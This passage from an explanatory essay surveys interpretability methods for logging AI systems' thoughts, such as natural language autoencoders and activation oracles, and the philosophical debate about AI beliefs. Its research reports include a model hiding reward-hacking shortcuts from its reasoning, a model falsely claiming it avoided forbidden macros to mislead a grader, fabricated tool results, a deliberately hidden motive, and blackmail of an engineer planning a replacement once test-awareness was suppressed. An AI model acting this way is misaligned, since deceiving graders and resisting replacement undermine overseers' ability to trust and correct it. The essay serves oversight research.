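Chalmers also describes two extensions. *Reason logging* would link each attitude to the earlier ones that played a substantial role in forming it. In the chess log, links would run from the goal of winning and the 0.8 judgement to the goal of moving the queen. These links are causal claims, so researchers could test them by intervening. For example, if they lowered the system's credence from 0.8 to 0.1, it should drop the goal of moving the queen. *Mechanism logging* would add the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude. Chalmers expects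 the whole programme to take decades.

### Written reasoning as a log

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This "chain of thought" looks like a log, since it consists of sentences in order and sometimes mentions goals and probabilities. It also affects the answer, because the model takes the text it has written as input. Chalmers allows that in the best case a chain of thought could serve as a kind of thought log.

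He gives three reasons why written reasoning usually falls short. First, it is often unfaithful. He cites experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in which models gave false accounts of why they had answered as they did. Second, it is likely to leave out important attitudes. Third, the method works only for systems that reason in writing. If another kind of system were made to write out a chain of thought, the writing would play no part in how the system worked, so there would be even less reason to expect it to be accurate.

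Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse record of its attitudes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

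According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), this was a small run that was not part of any production model. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who read only the reasoning might have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts when it was taking more.

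In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The penalized model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning remained worth reading. But a developer who punishes a model for what it writes in its reasoning can no longer treat that reasoning as an independent record.

Models also differ in how well they can control what they write there. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

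### Asking the model

Researchers can also ask a model directly about its internal states, but it is hard to tell whether the answer depends on those states or only imitates how people talk about their minds. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by creating known states in a model and asking about them. To make a vector for text in capitals, for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations on a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then told the model that someone might inject a thought into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

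In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting before the injected vector had affected anything it wrote, so it could not have inferred this from its own output. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". With nothing injected, none of the production models reported a thought in 100 trials. A log made from such reports would therefore contain few invented thoughts of this kind, but it would miss about four in five real ones, even when the researcher asked at the right moment.

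Another of Lindsey's experiments tested Claude's reports about its intentions. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's answer as if Claude had written it, and Claude then described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its report therefore depended on an earlier internal state, as an entry in a log should, but it was false because Claude had not chosen the word.

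Even a model that can report its states might not do so honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a follow-up question lets a model reread the whole conversation and draw conclusions it had not drawn at the time. A question such as "Was that a test?" may also give the model the idea that it was being tested.

### Asking another model about the activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained to play Taboo, which had to lead the user to guess the word "tree" without using it. The oracle reported both the goal and the secret word from that model's activations.

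Oracles suit thought logging that searches for particular attitudes, but their answers are hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. For example, if researchers ask whether a chatbot believes that its user has a nut allergy, an oracle could recover the user's sentence about the allergy and answer yes, even if the chatbot had not taken it into account.

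Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question changed the oracles' scores by as much as 10%. When they asked one oracle about a model's response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can use a natural language autoencoder, the method behind the edited couplet about the mouse, without asking a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both of its parts from copies of the model they want to study.

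The first copy, the *verbalizer*, reads a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers put an activation from the original model in place of one of the prompt's tokens, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, includes only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the passages without seeing the activation, and a final linear step turns its result into a guess at what the activation was. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the guess, the loss is their average squared distance:

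loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the descriptions. The verbalizer has to learn by reinforcement because it produces words. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to a close reconstruction. A penalty keeps its language from drifting too far from how it wrote at the start of training.

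The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early runs they degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give both copies a "warm start". They cut off passages of text at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 list its guesses about what a language model must be "thinking about" at each one. The verbalizer first learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the lists. The researchers admit that their prompt to Claude "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

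They measure progress by the share of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder reduces it to 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

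The two copies could in theory reach such scores by developing a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the words' ordinary meaning.

### Reading the descriptions in order

A series of descriptions from one conversation is fairly close to a log. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In five such conversations, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before Claude used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they began mentioning Russian before the user had written the word "vodka", and Claude still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected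 flawed training data, and then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

The timing of a description can also help distinguish one attitude from another. In a different test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Circuit tracing separately confirmed that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied more on that answer than on the tool's.

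### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Claude did not blackmail Kyle and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

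Because nobody can directly check whether Claude believed it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should make the belief more or less likely, and looked at whether the descriptions changed to match. They took 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each conversation, and counted Claude as aware of the test if the description of at least one token indicated awareness.

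The first comparison was between tests and real use. The method flagged Claude as thinking it was being tested at a rate above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. Among 50 real coding conversations, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for a well-known set of programming problems, and under 1% for ordinary conversations on the company's website.

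Second, they used steering vectors made by comparing a prompt that told Claude it was being tested with a similar prompt that did not. Adding these vectors raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting them lowered it. Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

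The three results agree in direction, but the rates mean little because they depend on how many tokens are sampled. If each description independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, the method would find awareness in about 40% of conversations with 50 tokens (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), but in only about 10% with ten. The method can also miss awareness that Claude expresses openly. On the blackmail test, the rate was lower than the share of runs in which Claude mentioned its suspicion in writing, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a very long response.

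It is also unclear how many of the flagged descriptions show a belief. In some of those counted as showing awareness, Claude is described as working through a question in the style of a certain benchmark. A student can recognise an exam-style question in a textbook without believing that they are sitting an exam. Making a prompt more realistic removes both the style and the evidence of a test, so it doesn't separate their effects. Steering leaves the text unchanged, but it might only make the idea of testing more active. To show that Claude believes it is in a test, researchers would need evidence that the state affects Claude's behaviour as such a belief would.

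### Editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have evidence of this kind for a different belief. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included in its instructions a line of code that rewarded even ones. Claude always gave an odd number without the line, but with it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions, however, referred to a reward for even numbers.

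The researchers edited the descriptions at the end of the line of code, changing "reward" to "penalty". As in the couplet experiment, they converted the edit into a change to Claude's activations, which they applied only at that token. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect.

This is better evidence about belief than the mouse couplet. The couplet edit contained the word "mouse", so it might just have made Claude more likely to write "mouse", while the word "penalty" has no such connection with odd numbers. But the edit may have made Claude less likely to choose even numbers in some other way, without changing what Claude believed about the reward. Researchers could test this by adding the same vector where the code rewards odd numbers. If the vector represents the change from reward to penalty, Claude should avoid odd numbers. If it only discourages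 even numbers, Claude should keep giving odd ones.

The original result is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Claude gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

### Finding a hidden motive

The auditing task tested whether the descriptions could reveal something investigators did not already suspect. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about an Oxford study that supposedly showed that the models used to score AI answers share 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on most of these preferences and to hide this. An AI investigator succeeded if it discovered that the model knew about these preferences and was exploiting them.

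Investigators with a natural language autoencoder won between 12% and 15% of the time without seeing the model's training data. According to Anthropic, those without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. A 15% success rate is low, but the descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, which would be very hard to guess. The descriptions helped investigators connect the odd behaviours with a single motive, but did not help them find many more of the behaviours.

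The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the network. One that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual preferences but not the scoring models, so a thought log kept at one layer can miss the motive that connects its entries. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights contained some knowledge of the invented study. It doesn't matter to an investigator whether "Oxford" came from the activation or from the verbalizer's memory. But a log entry is supposed to record what was active at a particular time, and the verbalizer might add things that the model knew but was not using.

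### Identifying an activation without describing it

The descriptions often make plainly false claims about the text. One description of the carrot couplet quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training. Claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than specific ones, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several nearby tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and try to confirm what they find by other methods.

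Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem comes from the training, which rewards any description that lets the reconstructor find the right activation, even a false one. At a party, "the man with the moustache" may be enough to find someone even if the moustache is fake. They compare this with written reasoning, where a model learns to produce text that accompanies a process and people then take the text for a report on the process.

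Chalnev independently developed a similar method. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. Chalnev took the 95.7% mostly as evidence that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good.

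Researchers have responded by checking accuracy separately. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) scores the amount of invented content in a description apart from the description's usefulness and writing quality. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it. Even a claim that passes this test may describe information that the network never uses.

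Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims directly. During a short final stage of training, another model acted as a judge, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When the researchers did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. In both cases, the judge could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, and it ignored claims about the model's inner state, which are what a thought log would consist of.

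Their other results show that the descriptions are more than a garbled copy of the text. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to identify the native language of the writers of English essays. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. The activations contained information that Qwen could not report, and the descriptions made some of it available.

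### Degrees, attitudes and reasons

In Lewis's format, each entry needs a time, a sentence, a degree and an attitude. A natural language autoencoder supplies the exact time, since each description belongs to one token. It also supplies sentences without researchers having to choose the possible contents in advance, as they do for a probe. This is its main advantage over the other methods for finding propositions.

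The descriptions do not reliably show how strongly a model believes something. They may contain words such as "likely", but no one has shown that these match the model's credences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their rates of test awareness are useful only for comparing conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean that Claude has a credence of 0.2 that it is in a test.

The descriptions do not label contents by attitude either. At the line break in the carrot couplet, they mention a rabbit as the likely ending, which could be a plan or a prediction. Sometimes the content makes the attitude easier to guess. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The descriptions presented this line as a trick to mislead the grader. That sounds like an intention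 to mislead, but the verbalizer might be producing the explanation that any suspicious reader would give.

Bazzani and Mossing tested a clearer case, in which Qwen had to look something up with a broken tool. Sometimes the model invented the result without admitting it. Descriptions of the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1% of descriptions of honest passages suggested fabrication. This is some evidence that the descriptions can distinguish what a model asserts from what it takes to be true.

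A system's reasons are even harder to record. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right answer, then one in which it marked a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they checked whether it would have made the same mistake without the square. The descriptions became no better at revealing this after the first fifth of training, and improvements to the method did not help. Bazzani and Mossing cite later work by Karvonen and colleagues in which natural language autoencoders, like several other methods, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

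This may be because activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Reason logging needs this information, because the square was a reason for Qwen's answer only if Qwen would have answered differently without it. Researchers may therefore have to identify reasons by changing something and rerunning the model, as Bazzani and Mossing did to find out which answers the square had influenced.

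The amount of text is a more practical obstacle. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it describes, so a conversation of 10,000 tokens would produce a log of five million. Bazzani and Mossing shortened the output by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This worked well for invented passages, where nearly every token carried signs of the invention, but badly for the secret word in Taboo, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's turn and was lost in the average. A logger that takes readings at fixed intervals could therefore record a lasting belief but miss a brief thought.

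### Words the model is ready to use

A cheaper method might cover every token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The researchers measure how a small change to an activation *h* in one layer would affect the activations in the final layer, at that token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

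J = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to use. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, for example, these tokens included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

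*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares these concepts to a neuroscientific theory that the brain makes a small part of its contents widely available for reasoning and report. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding activity, Claude still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. According to Anthropic, most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve this activity. The method may therefore pick out something like the occurrent attitudes that Chalmers would restrict a log to. It would miss anything a model does automatically, which could include a well-practised harmful habit.

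The study also provides some of the missing evidence about awareness of tests. In a blackmail test, the list included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the activity associated with being tested, the model blackmailed someone in 13 of 180 runs, which it had never done before. We would expect this if the model had believed it was in a test and had behaved well partly for that reason. It still blackmailed no one in the other 167 runs, so it probably had other reasons too.

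The output is still a list of single tokens. For a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick", but these words alone don't show whether the model intends a trick or suspects someone else of one. Researchers could use the list to choose which tokens to describe in full, then use interventions to work out the attitude.

The three models proposed earlier for the cake claim would be a good test of such a combination, because researchers would know what the log should contain: a supposition for the model playing a game, a belief for the one trained throughout on 450°F, and an entry that changes with the task for the one whose recipes and manuals disagree. A log that contained only "cakes bake at 450°F" for all three would have the right proposition but would not show which of the models believed it.

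## Whether AI systems should be described in these terms

Some philosophers hold that AI systems cannot believe anything. If they are right, even a log that distinguished the three cake models would be wrong. Others object to describing a neural network in terms of "belief" and "desire", or think that nobody needs these words once they know the algorithm. Still others accept that AI systems have beliefs but deny that looking inside the systems is the way to identify those beliefs.

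### Attitudes without minds

John Searle gave the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese locked in a room with a rulebook. The person receives notes in Chinese, follows the rules to match the symbols with other symbols, and sends out sensible replies in Chinese. The person understands none of the notes or replies, and Searle held that a computer following the same rules would not understand them either.

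Searle later distinguished three cases, which Cappelen and Dever discuss. A thirsty person really wants a drink. A dry lawn is "thirsty" only as a figure of speech. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" really means that the speaker is very thirsty, but it gets that meaning from the people who use it. On a view like Searle's, a chatbot's sentences also get their meaning from people, and they don't express any belief the chatbot has.

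Cappelen and Dever reply that the content of people's thoughts is borrowed too. People can think that quarks come in three colours only because they have learned words that already had a meaning. Even what we perceive depends on what evolution selected our senses to represent. Searle had already said that he didn't object to outside influences on content. By "intrinsic" he meant real content, as opposed to figures of speech and derived forms such as sentences and pictures. That distinction doesn't explain why a chatbot's internal states belong with sentences and pictures, so borrowed content alone neither rules out belief nor establishes it.

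In 2022, Murray Shanahan argued against saying that the language models of the time had beliefs or knowledge. He held that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in light of evidence from the world, and that a bare language model only continues text. This objection has weakened as the systems have changed. A software agent that runs a test, sees it fail and drops its first theory of the fault does much of what Shanahan required. These changes don't affect Searle's argument, which doesn't depend on what a system can do.

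Chalmers tries to avoid this dispute by using generalized propositional attitudes, like the thermostat's, which do not require a mind. The contents of these attitudes need not resemble sentences. For example, a mouse may have something like a map of its surroundings, which can be right or wrong although no sentence captures it. Chalmers leaves the question of whether any AI system has genuine beliefs to a separate project, which he calls mentalistic interpretability. He expects part of that dispute to be verbal, because "belief" has several closely related meanings.

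A neutral vocabulary lets people on both sides use the same evidence. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call people "inflationists" if they accept at least some everyday psychological descriptions of language models. An inflationist and an opponent could agree that a chatbot has a belief-like state about a nut allergy, and on what the chatbot will do next, but disagree about whether the state is a belief.

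### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers later introduced a second neutral term. In the abstract for the Simons Foundation seminar *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he describes the systems we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we would attribute that belief to it under an appropriate scheme for interpreting behaviour. Interpretivists say that meeting this condition is all there is to believing, but Chalmers doesn't claim that it amounts to belief.

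Even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, as he admits. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Unlike generalized attitudes, quasi-beliefs depend on behaviour. The two thermostats that switched on and off at the same temperatures would have the same quasi-beliefs, though one had a faulty sensor and stored different numbers. An interpreter who wants to detect that kind of error needs attitudes that depend on what is inside the system.

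Critics of the term "quasi-belief" say that the prefix hides how uneven AI systems are. It suggests a state that is roughly a belief in every setting, but a model may behave exactly like a believer in one setting and bizarrely in another. One critic compared the term to calling rationalisation "quasi-rationality". Invented excuses mislead because they resemble good reasoning, but a person who invents them isn't being slightly less rational than someone who reasons well.

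The model that used the inverse cube law in physics problems rejected it when criticising a text. Someone told only that the model quasi-believed the law would expect the first result and be surprised by the second. Chalmers responds to such cases by arguing that interpretation needs only a core of consistent behaviour, and that a system can lack quasi-beliefs on subjects where its behaviour is inconsistent. He also mentions Eric Schwitzgebel's idea of "in-between believing", for people who have no definite belief but lean one way in some contexts.

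The critics are right about how people are likely to use the word "quasi-believes", but the remedy is to state the context. "Quasi-believes the inverse cube law when solving problems" is accurate, and would still be accurate with "believes" or "represents" as the verb. No verb would make up for leaving the context out. The prefix is meant to leave open whether a system really has beliefs, and it becomes misleading if people use it to answer that question. Saying that a chatbot has *only* quasi-beliefs denies that it has real ones, and that claim needs an argument.

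### Old categories and new networks

We explain people by their beliefs and desires, and Anna Tsvetkov of Brown University says it is natural to ask whether we can explain neural networks the same way. But such explanations may not be very good even for people. Patricia and Paul Churchland regard belief and desire as parts of an old theory, "folk psychology", which neuroscience may replace much as chemistry replaced alchemy. If the theory fits human brains badly, we have little reason to expect it to fit a network that nobody designed around it.

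In 1990, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that if human memory works like a small neural network they had trained, there are no such things as beliefs. In everyday psychology, beliefs and desires are separate items that can cause behaviour one at a time. Alice might have two reasons to go to the office, to read her email and to see her assistant, and go only because of the first. The network learned to judge 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false, and the same weights stored all 16. When they trained another network on those sentences and one more, its weights were different throughout, and no part of it corresponded to the extra sentence.

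Later experiments weaken the argument that attitudes cannot act separately because they share parts of a network. Researchers can sometimes change one variable in a model's activations without changing others. In one experiment, they made a model answer as though Alice and Bob had swapped countries. But Ramsey, Stich and Garon were concerned with stored beliefs, and experiments on weights give less support to the idea that these can act separately. When researchers edited a single false fact into Llama's weights, the edit often produced one of the fact's consequences without the others.

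Chalmers replies that if human brains turned out to be organised like the small network, we would still explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires. That seems right about belief in general, but the example of Alice raises a narrower problem. If a chatbot's attitudes cannot separately cause its behaviour, there may be no fact about whether it refused a request because of a safety rule or because of the user's allergy. A log could then list both attitudes correctly without showing which was the reason.

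Chalmers grants the Churchlands' point that the terms are crude and expects researchers to replace them with better ones, though he doubts that anyone can do without something like goals and models of the world. Philosophers call replacing terms in this way conceptual engineering. The work on the cake claim is a modest example, since it replaced the question "Does the model believe this?" with three separate measures of belief depth.

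He adds that familiar psychological principles may fail for AI systems even if the categories still apply. For example, people usually work harder for a prize they want, but the language models that wrote essays for a sponsor did not. He thinks the exception is the principle that Stalnaker used to link belief and desire with action, because it is plausibly part of what belief and desire are.

### Two networks with the same log

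A different worry, from an online discussion of thought logging, is that a log of dispositional beliefs wouldn't distinguish what a system has stored from what it can work out. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy to two chatbots. One stores the allergy and, when asked about dessert, works out that the user shouldn't eat baklava. The other also stores "no baklava" as a separate fact. The log would describe both as believing that the user is allergic to nuts and shouldn't eat baklava.

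The user explains that the allergy is their brother's. The first chatbot will now suggest baklava, but the second may keep refusing to, because nothing connects its two facts. The log omits the information needed to predict this difference. The objector would rather describe the circuits directly, since they show which facts the network looks up and which it works out.

Chalmers could restrict the log to active attitudes, in which case the first chatbot would have no entry about baklava until someone asked about dessert. He could instead list only the conclusions that a system can reach with little computation, though someone would have to choose the cut-off. Reason logging is a better answer, because it would show a link from the allergy to the baklava in the first chatbot but not in the second.

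The objection succeeds against a bare list of attitudes, but not against a list that includes the reasons for them. Logging reasons is therefore much less optional than Chalmers suggests when he presents it as an extension, and it is the part that current methods do worst. The objection doesn't show that attitudes are the wrong things to record. Two people can also agree that a friend shouldn't eat baklava, one because of the allergy and the other because somebody told them so, and we deal with this by asking for their reasons.

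### When the algorithm explains everything

In principle, someone could predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm and inputs, without mentioning attitudes. Chalmers accepts this and adds that the algorithm will often give better predictions. He calls himself an explanatory pluralist, meaning he thinks most things have more than one good explanation. He argues for keeping attitudes because an algorithmic account may be too hard for people to follow, gives no reasons for what the system did, and misses generalisations.

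The point about comprehension is true, but it concerns our limits more than the system, and it would be weaker if better tools made algorithms easy to read. The point about reasons will not persuade sceptics, because they deny that the system has reasons and so think the account leaves nothing out.

Generality is the best of the three defences. Suppose two companies build software agents with different networks, and each agent believes that a fault is in the login code and wants to fix it. Both will open that file. If a test then shows that the fault is in the database, both will look there instead. A being that could follow every multiplication in both networks could predict each step, but without some notion like belief or goal it could not explain what the two predictions have in common. This defence has to be justified case by case, because it works only where attitudes support predictions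 across systems.

Cappelen and Dever give a quicker reply to sceptics who say that text prediction fully explains what a language model does. They ask whether "what it does" includes understanding questions and changing its mind. A sceptic who says yes concedes that the model has a mental life, and one who says no assumes the point in dispute. But a sceptic can avoid both answers by offering to explain only which words the model produces, described in neutral terms, and then asking what else needs explaining. The case of the two software agents is an answer to that question.

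### Whether internal evidence matters

Cappelen and Dever believe that language models have beliefs and desires, and that we find this out from ordinary observations rather than interpretability research. They start from observations such as that ChatGPT understood a question, and infer other mental states from how mental states are normally connected. In one example, Claude is asked how many results are possible when four runners finish a race with exactly one tie, between two of them. The answer is 36, because there are 6 ways to choose the pair and 6 ways to order the pair and the other two runners. If Claude says 36, they take this as a sign that it reasoned, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

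To show that internal evidence isn't *necessary*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a speaker whose brain contains a module with all the rules of grammar. The speaker rarely uses it when talking, and instead adapts remembered sentences with quick shortcuts. In idle moments, the module checks the results and corrects the shortcuts. They say that the speaker is following the rules of grammar, although someone who examined the brain during a conversation would find only the shortcuts. The checking could even happen outside the head, if other people did the correcting.

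This is a good reason not to conclude too much from a failed search, because a probe that finds no sign of a rule during one answer may have been used at the wrong time. But training history is already among the computational facts, so an interpreter who included it would find the module's influence. The example also concerns rules, which a community can maintain, whereas a chatbot's information that a particular user has a nut allergy must be in the system or its stored text, or the chatbot would treat that user like anyone else.

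Cappelen and Dever also argue that internal evidence isn't *sufficient*. Researchers sometimes work out which picture would activate a neuron most strongly. If it looks like a dog's snout, they may conclude that the network recognises dogs partly by their snouts. Cappelen and Dever object that the picture is only an arrangement of pixels, which the researchers have labelled. They add that if a pattern of neurons shaped like Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, that would not mean you were thinking about Argentina.

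That is right about the picture on its own, but researchers can also switch the neuron off. If the network then fails on dogs facing the camera and still recognises dogs from behind, that is evidence that the neuron helps it recognise dogs by their snouts. No such experiment would support the Argentina reading, because nothing else in the brain responds to the pattern's outline. Cappelen and Dever allow that findings from inside a network could support conclusions about thought when combined with further philosophical argument. This is a significant concession, because a theory of content supplies that kind of argument.

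Evidence can also be useful without being necessary or sufficient. Some people with flu have no fever, and many people with a fever have something else, but doctors still take temperatures. Behaviour is useful in the same way. Claude might say 36 because it has seen the puzzle before. To check, a researcher could ask about five runners, where the answer is 10 × 24 = 240, or could look for the two sixes inside the network and change one of them. Goldstein and Levinstein investigate both internal representations and dispositions to act, which seems better than relying on only one.

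### Who has the attitudes

For convenience, we have so far said that "Claude" or "the model" believes something. One set of weights may serve thousands of conversations at once and can play very different characters in them, so it is unclear what exactly has the belief. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several candidates for what has beliefs and other attitudes.

The weights by themselves are a poor candidate for the thing that has beliefs and desires, because they stay the same during a conversation and produce incompatible behaviour in different conversations. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a conversation may begin on a server in New York and continue on one in Texas, and each chip handles many conversations in parallel. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which is the whole conversation, even if the company switches to another model partway through.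 Beckmann and Butlin find a more plausible candidate in the *virtual instance*, which is one model running one conversation, on whatever hardware.

Beckmann and Butlin use the carrot couplet to explain the difference. If the company switches models just after Claude has written "His hunger", the new model receives the words but not the activations, which include any plan to end on "rabbit". It computes its own activations from the text and may finish with "grew into a lifelong habit". They conclude that the conversation has had two minds in succession. If the same model instead moves to another server, it recomputes almost exactly the same activations.

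Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through a conversation, because only the transcript and similar weights connect one step with the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more than a transcript could. When Llama 3 70B has read 100 tokens and processes another, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. But their own point about servers weakens this reply. If the model can rebuild those links from the transcript, then the transcript and the weights already determine them, much as Birch said. It is still disputed whether that connection is enough for something to last through the conversation.

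The last candidate is the character, or *persona*, which Beckmann and Butlin define as a stable set of dispositions that a model can return to, such as the helpful assistant. They tested how a persona persists in Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation in which the chatbot had drifted into describing itself as conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored activations for the chatbot's earlier words back towards the assistant. They asked both versions "who are you?" ten times. The unedited model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one a "language model". The experiment is small, but it suggests that a persona depends partly on the model's own past states and not only on rereading the text.

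What an interpreter should report depends on which of these candidates we choose. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to choose between writing a phishing email and writing a guide to spotting one. The assistant prefers the guide. Halfway through the conversation, the user's prompts turn the chatbot into a cruel character who prefers the phishing email.

| Who has the preference | What the log should say |
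|---|---|
| The weights | No settled preference, only a tendency to favour different tasks in different roles |
| The virtual instance or thread | It preferred the guide, then came to prefer the phishing email |
| The persona | The assistant preferred the guide, and a second character preferred the phishing email |

A safety team would look at training in response to the first entry, at what changed the chatbot's mind in response to the second, and at what brought out the cruel character in response to the third.

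In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues found that the assistant's preferences and the cruel character's were slightly opposed, with a correlation of −0.15. Yet a probe trained only on the assistant predicted the cruel character's preferences weakly but positively, at 0.24, and steering with it changed the choices of all six characters they tried. So the characters share some of the mechanism behind their preferences, even though they prefer different things. The researchers also looked for a further set of preferences common to every character, which might have belonged to a single agent behind them all, and found no clear sign of one.

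That favours attributing preferences to personas, but beliefs need not be attributed to them too. Suppose two users bring out the same persona in separate conversations, and one tells it that an election was postponed while the other says the election went ahead. If the persona is a single mind across conversations, it believes both. Beckmann and Butlin think this is strange but tolerable, like a person believing different things at different times. It is simpler to say that what a chatbot learns from a user belongs to that conversation, while its preferences belong to the persona and its general knowledge to the weights. A log can accommodate this by recording the model, conversation and persona for every entry, whichever of them turns out to be a mind.

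### Whether a thought log could wrong an AI system

Chalmers asks whether recording an AI system's thoughts without its consent could violate its privacy, as it would a person's. A more immediate problem is that a log of a chatbot's beliefs will be full of things its users have told it, such as who is allergic to nuts. Keeping the log can intrude on those users much as reading their private conversations would.

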